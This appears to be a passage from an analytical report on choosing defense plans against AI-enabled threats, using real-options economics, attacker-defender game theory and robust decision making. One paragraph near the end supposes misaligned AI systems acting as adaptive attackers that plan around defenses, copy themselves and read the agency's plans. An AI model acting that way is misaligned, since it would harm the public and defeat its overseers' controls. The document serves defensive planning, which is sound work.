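| Designs | Months of engineering | Attackers' tools or the defended systems change |
| Prototypes | Discovering that the design doesn't work | Nobody retests them after software updates |
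| Reserved production, as with vaccines | Waiting behind other buyers | The contract ends or the supplier converts the plant |
| Trained staff | Recruiting during a crisis | People leave or stop practicing |
| Legal authority | Arguing over who may act | The authority expires |

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, describes spending of this kind as insurance. One of his examples is a proposal for governments to license private regulators, who could respond faster than a ministry once a harm appears. Another is a library of historical records with tamper-proof timestamps, which would help people recognize AI-made forgeries of the past. The library is an option with a deadline, because a timestamp added after the forgeries have spread would prove very little.

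Options can also disappear because everyone invests in the same alternative. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of technology, which later made it hard to move to designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He worries that the same could happen with AI, and recommends funding several ways of building AI systems even if one dominates the market. Similarly, an agency that funds only one kind of intrusion detector may have nothing else to buy when attackers learn to evade it.

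### Waiting compared with piloting

An agency that simply waits for a warning has bought none of these things. Tewari's model shows why that matters. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If it pilots or waits, it later sees how good AI has become and decides whether to deploy. Deployment then earns the firm's own capability multiplied by the quality of the available AI, minus a fixed cost. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it raises the firm's capability. It is at least as good as waiting exactly when its cost *c* satisfies

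*c* ≤ δ · E[ max((*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0) − max(*kM* − *I*, 0) ]

where *k* is the firm's capability, *ℓ* is what the pilot adds to it, *M* is the future quality of AI, *I* is the cost of deployment, and δ discounts the future. E stands for the expected value. The zeros are there because the firm can decide not to deploy.

In Tewari's numerical example, AI quality starts at 1 and deployment costs 2. A firm that waited has a capability of 0.8, so deployment is worthwhile only if AI quality reaches 2.5. A pilot costing 0.12 raises capability to 1.2 and lowers that threshold to about 1.67. If the firm expects AI quality to reach 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting only 0.014. But if it expects 1.4, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting about zero, so piloting is not always better than waiting.

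More uncertainty about *M*, with the same average, raises the value of both piloting and waiting, since the firm can take advantage of good outcomes and decline to deploy in bad ones. This added uncertainty doesn't change the value of deploying immediately, which depends heavily on how much of AI's later improvement the installed system can absorb. With an expected quality of 1.8, immediate deployment is worth −0.098 if the system absorbs a fifth of the improvement and 0.358 if it absorbs four-fifths. Similarly, there is less reason to wait before deploying an AI defense if engineers can easily update it when attacks change.

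These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, but his distinction is still useful for the agency. For cyber defense, the broad plan amounts to waiting, because the agency would have to start a countermeasure from nothing after a warning and would probably finish too late. The staged plan is closer to a pilot. Tewari also warns that a firm may learn nothing lasting from a pilot built around one AI model's current interface. Likewise, staff who have practiced only against this year's attack software may not be ready for next year's.

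The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal objected in 2004 that not every staged decision is a real option. In Tewari's summary, an option requires a credible right to take the later step, a limit on what the holder can lose, and a meaningful decision about whether to proceed. The staged plan could fail all three requirements. The agency might lack the authority to install the countermeasure on privately owned power systems. Upkeep might grow well beyond 3. The program might also continue for years because no official wants to be responsible for canceling it.

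Tewari recommends that firms decide in advance what would lead them to deploy and what would lead them to give up, since a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense. A rule for giving up is harder to follow in defense, because an agency rarely gets evidence that an attack will never happen as clear as a firm's evidence that a product isn't profitable.

### Learning about AI by waiting or by deploying

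Economists have used related models to study how fast society should adopt AI when nobody knows how harmful it will be. Their conclusions depend largely on how they assume society learns.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns only through the passage of time. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one only if

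*Qₙ* − *Qₒ* > *μλη* · [ *Qₒ*/(*ρ* − *gₒ*) + (*d* − 1)*Qₙ*/(*ρ* − *gₙ*) ]

The left side is the immediate gain in output from replacing the old technology, of quality *Qₒ*, with the new one, of quality *Qₙ*. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It is the product of the probability *μ* that a disaster will ever come, the rate *λ* at which it would arrive, the chance *η* that the sector can't switch back, and the lasting loss if it can't. That lasting loss depends on the damage *d* relative to the sector's output, the discount rate *ρ*, and the growth rates *gₒ* and *gₙ* of the old and new technologies.

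Adoption should be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows as the technology's abilities do, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

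Gans reaches different conclusions by assuming that society learns about harms only by using AI. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it causes damage of 3 in each period if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below one-third. If full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then reverse it, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 0.49, so a regulator may accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

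The result changes when adoption is irreversible. A regulator that expects AI to be beneficial should then adopt it more slowly than if it could not learn, while one that expects AI to be harmful may still allow a little adoption as an experiment. If laboratories can find the harms without any adoption, learning is never a reason to speed up. These results concern hypothetical regulators, and the papers offer little evidence on which kind of learning is more realistic for the threats in this example.

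*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also assumes that use produces information, but adds a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than society is. Taxing the harm would not correct for this optimism, because a developer who expects little harm also expects to pay little tax. The best policy in the model is to limit a risky system to a group of test users, then approve or withdraw it depending on the results. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But the argument for testing holds only if regulators can withdraw the system. If they cannot, the policy reduces to approving systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

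*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. A firm chooses how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as information arrives. The firm may scale up more slowly than the cap allows, and because it has more to gain from speed than society does, any reason good enough to make it slow down is also good enough for society. When the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive limit is also the only policy that both achieves this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

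### From slowing a technology to delaying a defense

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology can also become safer over time, for example because researchers develop vaccines or governments write new rules. They assume that harms are at least as hard to mitigate at larger scales as at smaller ones. Slowing the technology then has a second benefit, but only if someone builds defenses in the meantime, so the benefit disappears if the defense agency is also waiting.

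The distinction between kinds of learning carries over to defenses fairly well. If an agency can find out whether a filter works only by using it, and can switch the filter off again, it has a good reason to deploy the filter early. A redesign of the power grid is much harder to undo, so a trial in one region makes more sense. Broad defenses can also make an option less valuable. Gans finds that when society learns by using a reversible technology, investments that reduce harm also reduce the value of learning. Similarly, in the running example, if the broad package alone cut the cyber loss to 25 instead of 40, the option would save only 5 in a cyberattack, which at a probability of 0.6 just covers its cost of 3.

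Quiet years may be weaker evidence of safety from AI attacks than they are in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In the model, a disaster that is coming is equally likely to arrive in any year, so 20 quiet years would reduce the probability of disaster from 20 to about 8 percent. Attackers, however, may be quiet because they can't yet do what they want. An agency reassured by the quiet could let its options lapse just as the threat becomes real.

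The larger difference is that delaying a dangerous technology postpones its benefits but keeps people away from its harms, while delaying a defense leaves people exposed. So when the harm is irreversible, the same reasoning that supports holding back AI in Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports building defenses sooner. A defense agency can't recover money spent on an unnecessary countermeasure, but it also can't reverse deaths that occur because a countermeasure wasn't ready.

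Suppose that the cyberattack would also do permanent damage worth 40 unless some cyber defense was already in place. A late warning now adds 60 to the staged plan's loss from the attack instead of 20, and its expected loss becomes 35 + 36*q*. The mixed plan includes cyber defenses from the start, so its expected loss is still 40.8. Staging is now better only if *q* is below about 0.16, down from 0.48. Options therefore suit threats that build up visibly and do repairable damage. They are a poor substitute for a finished defense against a pathogen whose first outbreak may also be the first warning.

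## Models with an attacker who adapts

The calculations so far treated the probability of each threat as independent of what the agency buys. That is reasonable for an earthquake or a software accident. But an attacker may study the defenses and choose a threat they handle badly, so the probabilities depend on the plan. If the probability of the cyberattack is 0.7, the cyber-tailored plan has an expected loss of 35.5, the lowest of the four original plans. If attackers see that plan and switch to the pathogen, however, the loss is 90. Security researchers call this switching *displacement*.

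Minimax regret and robust decision making (RDM) can be used without probabilities, but that doesn't solve the problem of an attacker who adapts. Both methods usually still assume that the same futures are possible whichever plan the agency chooses.

### The running example as a game

Suppose a single attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, knows the loss table and can carry out any of the three threats. Whichever plan the agency adopts, the attacker will cause that plan's worst loss, so the agency should follow maximin and choose the broad plan, at a loss of 50. This outcome is also stable, because when the agency has the broad plan and the attacker uses the unforeseen threat, neither can do better by switching alone.

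Maximin has a better justification here than it did earlier because this attacker, unlike nature, is trying to produce the worst case. The staged plan, which did well at many probabilities of a cyberattack, now loses 53 because the attacker avoids the one threat that its option covers.

Now suppose that the attacker can't use the unforeseen threat. The broad plan is still the best plan to adopt openly, again with a loss of 50. But the agency can do better by drawing lots and hiding the result. If it picks the broad plan with probability 6/7 and the bio-tailored plan with probability 1/7, the average losses are:

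- Cyberattack: (6/7) × 40 + (1/7) × 80 ≈ 45.7
- Pathogen: (6/7) × 50 + (1/7) × 20 ≈ 45.7

The attacker can't push the average loss above 45.7, even if they know the odds of the draw, as long as the result stays secret. Secrecy can therefore make a tailored defense worth more. The bio-tailored plan is a poor choice when the attacker can see it, because it invites a cyberattack that causes a loss of 80, but a small chance that the agency has it makes the pathogen less attractive. This doesn't work if the attacker can also use the unforeseen threat, because the same draw would then allow an average loss of 57.

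The guarantee covers only the average, and an unlucky draw followed by a cyberattack still means a loss of 80. The gain also depends on the available plans, none of which splits money between broad and bio-tailored defenses. If a seventh of the bio-tailored budget bought a seventh of its benefit, the agency could spend that much openly and get the same 45.7 without secrecy. Randomizing is therefore most useful for defenses that cannot be divided. It also suits choices that come up often. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) mentions randomized patrol planning for aviation security as one application. A guard can change routes every day, but a vaccine program lasts years and involves too many people to stay secret for long.

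### More defense can bring more attack

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker decide how hard to try. Their defender divides spending between protection against terrorism, *d₁*, and protection against natural disasters, *d₂*. The attacker chooses an effort *a*. With a single target, the two sides maximize

Attacker: *P₁*(*a*, *d₁*) · *u_A* − *g_A*(*a*)

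Defender: [*P₁*(*a*, *d₁*) + *P₂*(*d₂*)] · *u_D* − *g_D*(*d₁* + *d₂*)

*P₁* and *P₂* are the probabilities of damage from an attack and from a disaster. The attacker values the damage at *u_A*, and the defender values it at *u_D*, which is negative. *g_A* and *g_D* are the cost functions for the attacker's effort and the defender's spending. Effort and spending both have diminishing returns, and the chance of a successful attack approaches zero as defense increases. Both sides know all of these functions. Adding the two probabilities is an approximation that works when both are small.

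In one of their examples, the chance of a successful attack is *a* / [10(*a* + *d₁* + *c*)], where *c* is the security the target already had, and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. The attacker's best effort is then

*a* = √(*u_A*(*d₁* + *c*)/10) − *d₁* − *c*

until this reaches zero. Take a highly motivated attacker, with *u_A* = 500 and *c* = 1. Without any new defense, the attacker's effort is about 6 and the attack has an 8.6 percent chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5, the effort doubles to 12.5 and the chance falls to 5 percent. A planner who assumed that the effort would stay at 6 would have expected 3.3 percent. Beyond 11.5, more defense makes the attacker try less hard, and at 49 they give up. An attacker with *u_A* = 25 never tries harder in response to defense and gives up at 1.5, so a planner who ignored the reaction would underestimate what the defense achieves.

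More defense can therefore raise or lower an attacker's effort, depending on how much the attacker wants to succeed and how much defense is already in place. This matters for AI defense because agencies will often spend at the low end of the range, where a determined attacker responds to added defense by trying harder.

Zhuang and Bier also conclude that defenders should generally advertise their defenses. A defender who goes first can reveal the same defenses they would otherwise have kept secret, and will do at least as well as by keeping them secret if the attacker has a unique best reply to those defenses. Visible defenses can also deter an attack altogether, which secret ones can't do in the model because a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing on defense, and the attacker knows that.

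The running example doesn't meet the condition, so it doesn't contradict this result. When the agency draws lots with probabilities 6/7 and 1/7, the cyberattack and the pathogen are equally good for the attacker, who would gain by seeing the result of the draw. The attacker in the example also always attacks, so deterrence is impossible. A sensible policy would be to advertise defenses that could make attackers give up and hide those that would only redirect them.

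### When broad protection wins

Redirection becomes a bigger problem as the number of targets grows. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the defender has a single target and spends 1 on protecting it from terrorism and nothing on protecting it from disasters. They then add a second target, where success is worth 30 times as much to the attacker as at the first. The attacker ignores the first target, so the defender stops protecting it from terrorism and spends 0.4 on protecting it from disasters. The defender also spends 0.5 on protecting the second target from terrorism.

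Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening many targets against attack is often poor value, which makes disaster protection and measures that work against all hazards relatively more attractive. They suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism. But their model doesn't include a measure that works against both attacks and disasters, so it supports all-hazards protection only indirectly.

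*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who can buy protection against disasters, against terrorism or against both (all-hazards protection), and a terrorist who chooses how hard to attack. If all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender buys only that. As its unit cost rises, the defender adds whichever narrow protection is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying all-hazards protection once a unit of it costs more than a unit of each narrow protection combined. If the narrow protections cost 2 and 3 per unit, for example, the limit is 5.

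A useful test of a broad defense against AI threats is whether it costs less than the narrow defenses needed to replace it. The test makes sense only if a unit of broad protection is as effective against each threat as a unit of the narrow defense against that threat. If the broad defense is half as strong against each threat, the price limit should be halved. The limit should rise with the number of threats covered, since more narrow defenses would be needed to replace the broad one. The test undervalues protection against unforeseen threats because they have no narrow defenses to price.

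The model also covers three orders of play: the defender moves first, the terrorist moves first, or both move at once. A side whose costs are low enough relative to its opponent's prefers to move first, because it can then deter the opponent entirely. AI could shift this advantage toward attackers if it reduces the cost of attacks more than the cost of defenses.

A related choice is between hardening targets one by one and protecting them all together. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models this choice for both deliberate attacks and natural disasters, and applies the model to a case study. Its examples of overarching protection are border security, public health, emergency response and intelligence.

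A simplified calculation shows why the number of targets matters. Suppose there are *n* equally valuable targets, and spending *c* on one cuts an attack's chance of success there to e^(−*λc*), where *λ* measures how effective hardening is. The attacker picks the weakest target, so the defender has to spread the budget *B* evenly, which leaves a chance of e^(−*λB*/*n*). Spending the whole budget on an overarching measure with effectiveness *μ* leaves a chance of e^(−*μB*), so the overarching measure is better when *μ* is greater than *λ*/*n*. With 50 similar hospitals, it only has to be more than a fiftieth as effective per dollar as hardening one hospital. This advantage shrinks if attackers can reach only a few of the hospitals, or if the defender knows which one they want.

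Overarching protection can also act as an outer wall. In the model of Levitin and Hausken (2012), an attacker has to break through the collective protection before destroying anything behind it. The attacker then has to destroy only one part if the system needs all of them, but every part if they can replace each other. A power grid with no spare transformers therefore needs protection behind the wall more than a grid with several spares does.

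### The dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment

In the 2000s, a serious dispute arose in the United States over whether official risk assessments should model an attacker's choices. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a computer-based assessment of the risk from deliberate releases of 28 biological agents. It used an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack. Experts supplied the probabilities for the branches, including those that represent terrorists' decisions. The department intended the resulting priorities to guide biodefense spending.

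In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and disease models too detailed for the available data. The assessment also gave officials only relative risks, so they couldn't tell how large any risk was. The committee's more basic objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Terrorists watch US defenses and adjust to them, so the probability of an attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

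The committee did not reject probability. It wrote that probability theory suits the task and needs no replacement, and it wanted the department to explore other models in addition to event trees. It proposed three:

- a decision model that officials could run on ordinary commercial software
- a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments made available
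- a game-theoretic model that varies the expected consequences at random to reflect uncertainty about them

The criticism also applied to a formula common in US security planning, which defines risk as the product of threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examined how the formula is used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. One weakness is that the factors may be related. Suppose a site is unguarded on a tenth of days, attacks succeed only on those days, and attacks also come on a tenth of days. Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.01 chance of a successful attack on a given day. But if the attacker strikes only when the site is unguarded, every attack succeeds and the true chance is 0.1. The formula would rank this site below one with the same consequence where both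 factors are a steady 0.2, although the second site's chance of a successful attack is only 0.04.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox and his colleagues favored models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and chooses accordingly.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the older approach in 2010. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that basing probabilities on current knowledge is no different for terrorists than for natural hazards. Brown and Cox reply in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that the attacker may have different knowledge. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can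 reduce deaths from one attack to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. On current knowledge, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should guard against B.

But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. B would work with probability 0.6, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise they try A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Guarding against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defense saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct but left out what the attacker would know by the time of the attack.

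When the defender does not know what the attacker can research, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with the facts and choosing the defense with the lowest worst-case expected loss. They give two more cases. In one, the attacker can learn nothing useful about either attack. In the other, the attacker can learn whether each attack would work, and prefers A if both would. The split defense allows at most 144,000 expected deaths in any of the three cases. Guarding against B allows 60,000 if the attacker learns nothing, but 342,000 if the attacker learns about both attacks.

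Brown and Cox also show how defenders can misread records of past attacks. In their invented data, both elite and ordinary attackers succeeded about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Overall, however, type A attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B only 11 percent, because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of the type B attacks. The overall rates make type A look like the greater weakness, but if better defenses against it push attackers toward type B, both groups will succeed more often.

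These examples show that the official assessment's method can recommend the wrong defense even when the experts' estimates are good. This refutes the claim that an attacker makes no fundamental difference. The examples are too small to show how far off the assessment was.

### Attackers who know less than game theory assumes

Game theory can overestimate attackers. Shan and Zhuang report the criticism that it assumes terrorists know more and can compute more than they really can. They add that it often recommends too little hedging, because it protects only against the few most damaging attacks. An attacker who misreads the defenses, or has a grudge against one hospital, may do something that the model rules out. Zhuang and Bier accept that their assumption of shared knowledge is limiting, but they expect relaxing it to change little. Their reason is that earlier work in which the defender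 was unsure what the attacker valued led to some hedging but not to a radically different game.

Two main methods relax the assumption. *Intelligent-adversary risk analysis*, which Gregory Parnell and colleagues applied to bioterrorism, keeps the tree but treats the attacker's branches as choices. *Adversarial risk analysis* goes further. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge. The defender imagines many possible attackers with different goals, abilities and beliefs, and works out how each would respond to a given plan. The defender then uses the share who choose a particular attack as the probability of that attack under the plan.

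The table shows the loss in the running example for four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Broad | Cyber-tailored | Bio-tailored | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can carry out only the cyberattack | 40 | 10 | 80 | 22 |
| Sees the plan and picks the cyberattack or the pathogen | 50 | 90 | 80 | 66 |
| Sees the plan and picks any of the three threats | 50 | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| Tosses a coin between the cyberattack and the pathogen | 45 | 50 | 50 | 44 |

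Suppose the agency gives the first three kinds of attacker probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of a cyberattack is 0.6 under the cyber-tailored plan but 0.9 under the bio-tailored one. The expected loss is 40.2 for the mixed plan, 43 for the cyber-tailored plan and 44 for the broad plan. If AI tools gave more attackers a choice of methods, so that the first two probabilities became 0.4 and 0.5, the broad plan would have the lowest expected loss, at 46, compared with 49 for the mixed plan. Broad defenses therefore become more valuable as attackers become more versatile. The agency still has to supply probabilities, but they now describe attackers instead of attacks, and intelligence services may find attackers easier to investigate.

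Shan and Zhuang use a simpler model, in which the government divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas. With probability *q*, the attacker is strategic and strikes wherever the expected damage is highest. Otherwise, the attacker ignores the defenses and picks a target according to fixed odds. Shan and Zhuang ask whether it does more harm to wrongly assume that the attacker is certainly strategic or that they certainly aren't.

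In one of their cases, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago, and defenses are not very cost-effective. A government that assumes this attacker puts all its money into those two cities. Its expected property loss is about $7.5 million if the assumption is right, but $57 million if a strategic attacker strikes San Francisco instead. A government that assumes a strategic attacker covers six cities and loses about $21 million either way. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker therefore adds about $13 million to the loss, compared with $36 million for wrongly assuming a non-strategic one. The six-city plan has the lower expected loss unless the probability of a non-strategic attacker exceeds 0.73.

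This was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's main comparison. It stayed above 0.58 when they varied the budget, although they acknowledge that it can fall below 0.5 in extreme cases. The result depends on who the non-strategic attacker is. In the main comparison, that attacker chooses among the most valuable cities, which the game-based plan also defends. Someone who attacked a small town for private reasons would be a harder test. Shan and Zhuang also assume that the government knows the non-strategic attacker's odds, which it rarely would.

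In the running example, suppose a non-strategic attacker chooses the cyberattack with probability 0.7, and a strategic attacker chooses the most damaging of the three threats. The broad plan beats the other three original plans once the probability that the attacker is strategic exceeds about 0.24. But the staged plan, if its warning comes in time, beats the broad plan until that probability reaches about 0.79. Even if the attacker avoids the cyberattack, the agency can lose at most 3 more under the staged plan than under the broad plan.

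### Putting an attacker inside an ensemble of futures

Analysts who use RDM can include adaptation by having each future specify an attacker instead of a fixed attack. The future describes what the attacker wants, what they can do, how much of the defense they see and how they decide. For every combination of plan and future, the simulation lets the attacker respond to the plan and then records the loss. The same attacker may therefore choose different attacks under different plans.

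Brown and Cox's examples suggest some features to vary. One is the attacker's patience, since one of their attackers waits until the chance of success is high enough. Another attacker reads the defender's ranking of threats and avoids both the most likely, which the defender may be ready for, and the least likely, which may be too hard. A third uses the ranking to find the attack most likely to succeed. A published threat assessment would mislead its authors in the second case and help the attacker in the third.

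If the agency treats the four attackers in the table as the futures and requires a loss of no more than 50, the broad plan passes against all of them. The mixed and cyber-tailored plans fail against the two attackers who see the plan and switch. This analysis is more useful to the agency than a list of threats because it shows that the important fact about attackers is whether they can switch.

Minimax regret, however, now favors the mixed plan, whose largest regret is 22, over the broad plan, whose largest regret is 30. In the original table, the mixed plan's largest regret came from the pathogen, against which the bio-tailored plan would have done much better. An attacker who can switch would not use the pathogen against the bio-tailored plan, so that regret disappears. If the analyst adds an attacker who can use only the pathogen, the regret returns and the rule picks the broad plan again.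 Whoever lists the attackers can therefore still influence which plan is chosen. Modeling attackers also takes more computation, since the analyst must solve the attacker's problem for every plan. Shan and Zhuang warn that game-theoretic models may not scale well to problems of realistic size.

### Criminals, states and misaligned AI systems

Profit-seeking criminals fit Zhuang and Bier's model fairly well, because they weigh effort against reward and may give up. They fit the running example less well because they want money, not the largest possible loss to society, so planning against the most damaging attack can exaggerate the danger. There are also many of them, and a defense that sends them from one hospital to another may do little for the country as a whole.

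States come closer to the informed attacker of game theory. They can research several attacks, wait for a good moment and spy on defenses, so an agency shouldn't rely heavily on a secret draw against them. But a state may want to limit the damage to avoid retaliation, which none of these models includes. A state could also keep an attack in reserve for a war, so years without an attack would be weak evidence that it had been deterred.

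Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, are the hardest to classify. If a system causes harm by accident and takes no account of defenses, it belongs with natural disasters in Zhuang and Bier's model, and fixed probabilities are acceptable in principle. If it plans around defenses, it is an adaptive attacker, but the defender may not know what its goals are or how readily it will expend effort. A system that can easily run many copies of itself might not give up when defenses improve, which would weaken the case for advertising them. It might also have access to the computers that hold the agency's plans, and a randomized defense offers no protection against an attacker that can see which option was selected.

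## Simulation studies that test plans against many futures

The examples so far have three or four futures, few enough to check by hand. A real agency doesn't know how large an attack will be, how closely it will resemble the forecast or how well each defense will work, and each combination of these possibilities is a different future. Robust decision making (RDM) uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of these futures.

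RDM has its roots in an argument at RAND, a US research organization that was building combat simulations in the early 1980s. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed two months to get there, and skeptics challenged RAND's modelers to predict the war in the meantime. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. RDM offers one answer, that a model too poor to predict the future may still show what kind of future would defeat a plan.

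### The procedure, applied to the defense plans

An RDM study starts with the people who have a stake in the decision. They list the uncertainties they can't control, the options they have, the models that connect options to results, and the measures of success. For a small version of the running example, suppose there are two uncertainties. One is the severity *s* of the attack, from half to one and a half times what the agency expects. The other is the mismatch *m* between the attack and the forecast cyberattack, from 0 (exactly as forecast) to 1 (as different as a pathogen). The model consists of three formulas for the loss:

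- Broad: *s*(40 + 10*m*)
- Cyber-tailored: *s*(10 + 80*m*)
- Mixed: *s*(22 + 44*m*)

At the expected severity, these give the same losses as the original table for the cyberattack (*m* = 0) and the pathogen (*m* = 1). The agency counts a plan as successful if its loss is 50 or less.

The analyst then runs every plan in every future. If the futures are spread evenly over both ranges, the broad plan fails in 38 percent of them, the cyber-tailored plan in 44 percent and the mixed plan in 34 percent. Real studies have many more inputs. In an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. They required their model to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use, which ruled out many combinations of inputs.

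These percentages are not probabilities of failure, because the futures are not assumed to be equally likely. Knowing where the failures occur is more useful. Finding this out is called *scenario discovery*, and analysts often do it with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. The analyst then picks one of the resulting boxes.

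Two scores help with that choice. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and *density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. For the cyber-tailored plan, the box with *m* above 0.5 and *s* above 0.8 has 76 percent coverage and 96 percent density. Widening it to *m* above 0.4 and *s* above 0.7 raises coverage to 92 percent but lowers density to 85 percent. Analysts also prefer boxes that restrict only a few inputs, because officials have to understand the boxes.

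The broad plan has a simpler weakness. The box with *s* above 1.1, at any level of mismatch, has a coverage of 94 percent and a density of 90 percent. The two plans fail in similar numbers of futures, but the broad plan fails when the attack is larger than expected, while the cyber-tailored plan fails mainly when the attack is of a different kind than expected.

Probabilities can be brought back in at this point, but advisers only need to agree on which side of a threshold they fall. Suppose the advisers disagree about how likely the attack is to be more than 10 percent larger than expected, and treat futures on the same side of that line as equally likely. The broad plan is then less likely to fail than the cyber-tailored plan if the probability of such a large attack is below about 0.51. Advisers who put it at 0.1 and 0.4 would both find the broad plan less likely to fail, so they don't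 need to settle their disagreement.

The last step is to revise the plans and test them again. A natural candidate is the staged plan from earlier, which adds an option on a cyber countermeasure to the broad package. If the option becomes less useful in proportion to the mismatch, the staged plan fails in 20 percent of futures when the warning always comes in time and in 45 percent when it always comes too late. It fails less often than the mixed plan if the warning is late in fewer than about 54 percent of futures. The analyst would therefore add the timing of the warning to the list of uncertainties and start again.

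### Different measures of robustness

RDM lets analysts choose how to define success across many futures. They can count failures, look at the worst loss or calculate regret, and these measures can rank the same plans differently, as they do for the three original plans in the simulation.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 38% | 75 | 45 |
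| Cyber-tailored | 44% | 135 | 60 |
| Mixed | 34% | 99 | 24 |

The mixed plan has the fewest failures and the smallest regret, while the broad plan has the smallest worst-case loss. Simulating more futures wouldn't settle which plan is best, because the measures reflect different views about what matters.

The same thing happens with serious models. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked climate policies under several criteria, using the UN climate panel's ranges for costs and damages. Attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount rate, which economists have argued about for decades. For an agency, this means the choice of criterion deserves as much debate as the choice of forecast.

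### RDM and info-gap on the same problem

Analysts have rarely tried both RDM and info-gap analysis on one problem. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applies both to choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. In this problem, the climate might respond abruptly past some unknown threshold, and society may learn more about that threshold over time. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, which criticizes a 2011 draft of the paper, the study compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, using a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy.

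The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues trace the differences to three features of the methods:

- **The order of the analysis.** Info-gap starts from a best estimate, while RDM starts from a plan and searches a wide set of futures for the conditions that defeat it.
- **The treatment of gains and losses.** Info-gap has one measure for protection against bad surprises and another for the chance of good ones. RDM often uses regret, which counts a missed gain in the same way as a loss.
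- **The use of imprecise probabilities.** RDM can test plans against a whole set of probability distributions. Info-gap usually works outward from one.

The agreement is mildly reassuring for an agency that can afford only one kind of analysis. But both analyses used the same climate model, so an error in that model could have skewed both in the same way.

Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap is local is stronger here than usual, because there were only 2,662 combinations and the researchers could easily have checked each strategy against all of them. The complaint doesn't apply to RDM, which doesn't need a central estimate. In his review, he also objects that the draft did not specify the function that produced the results, so outsiders could not reproduce them.

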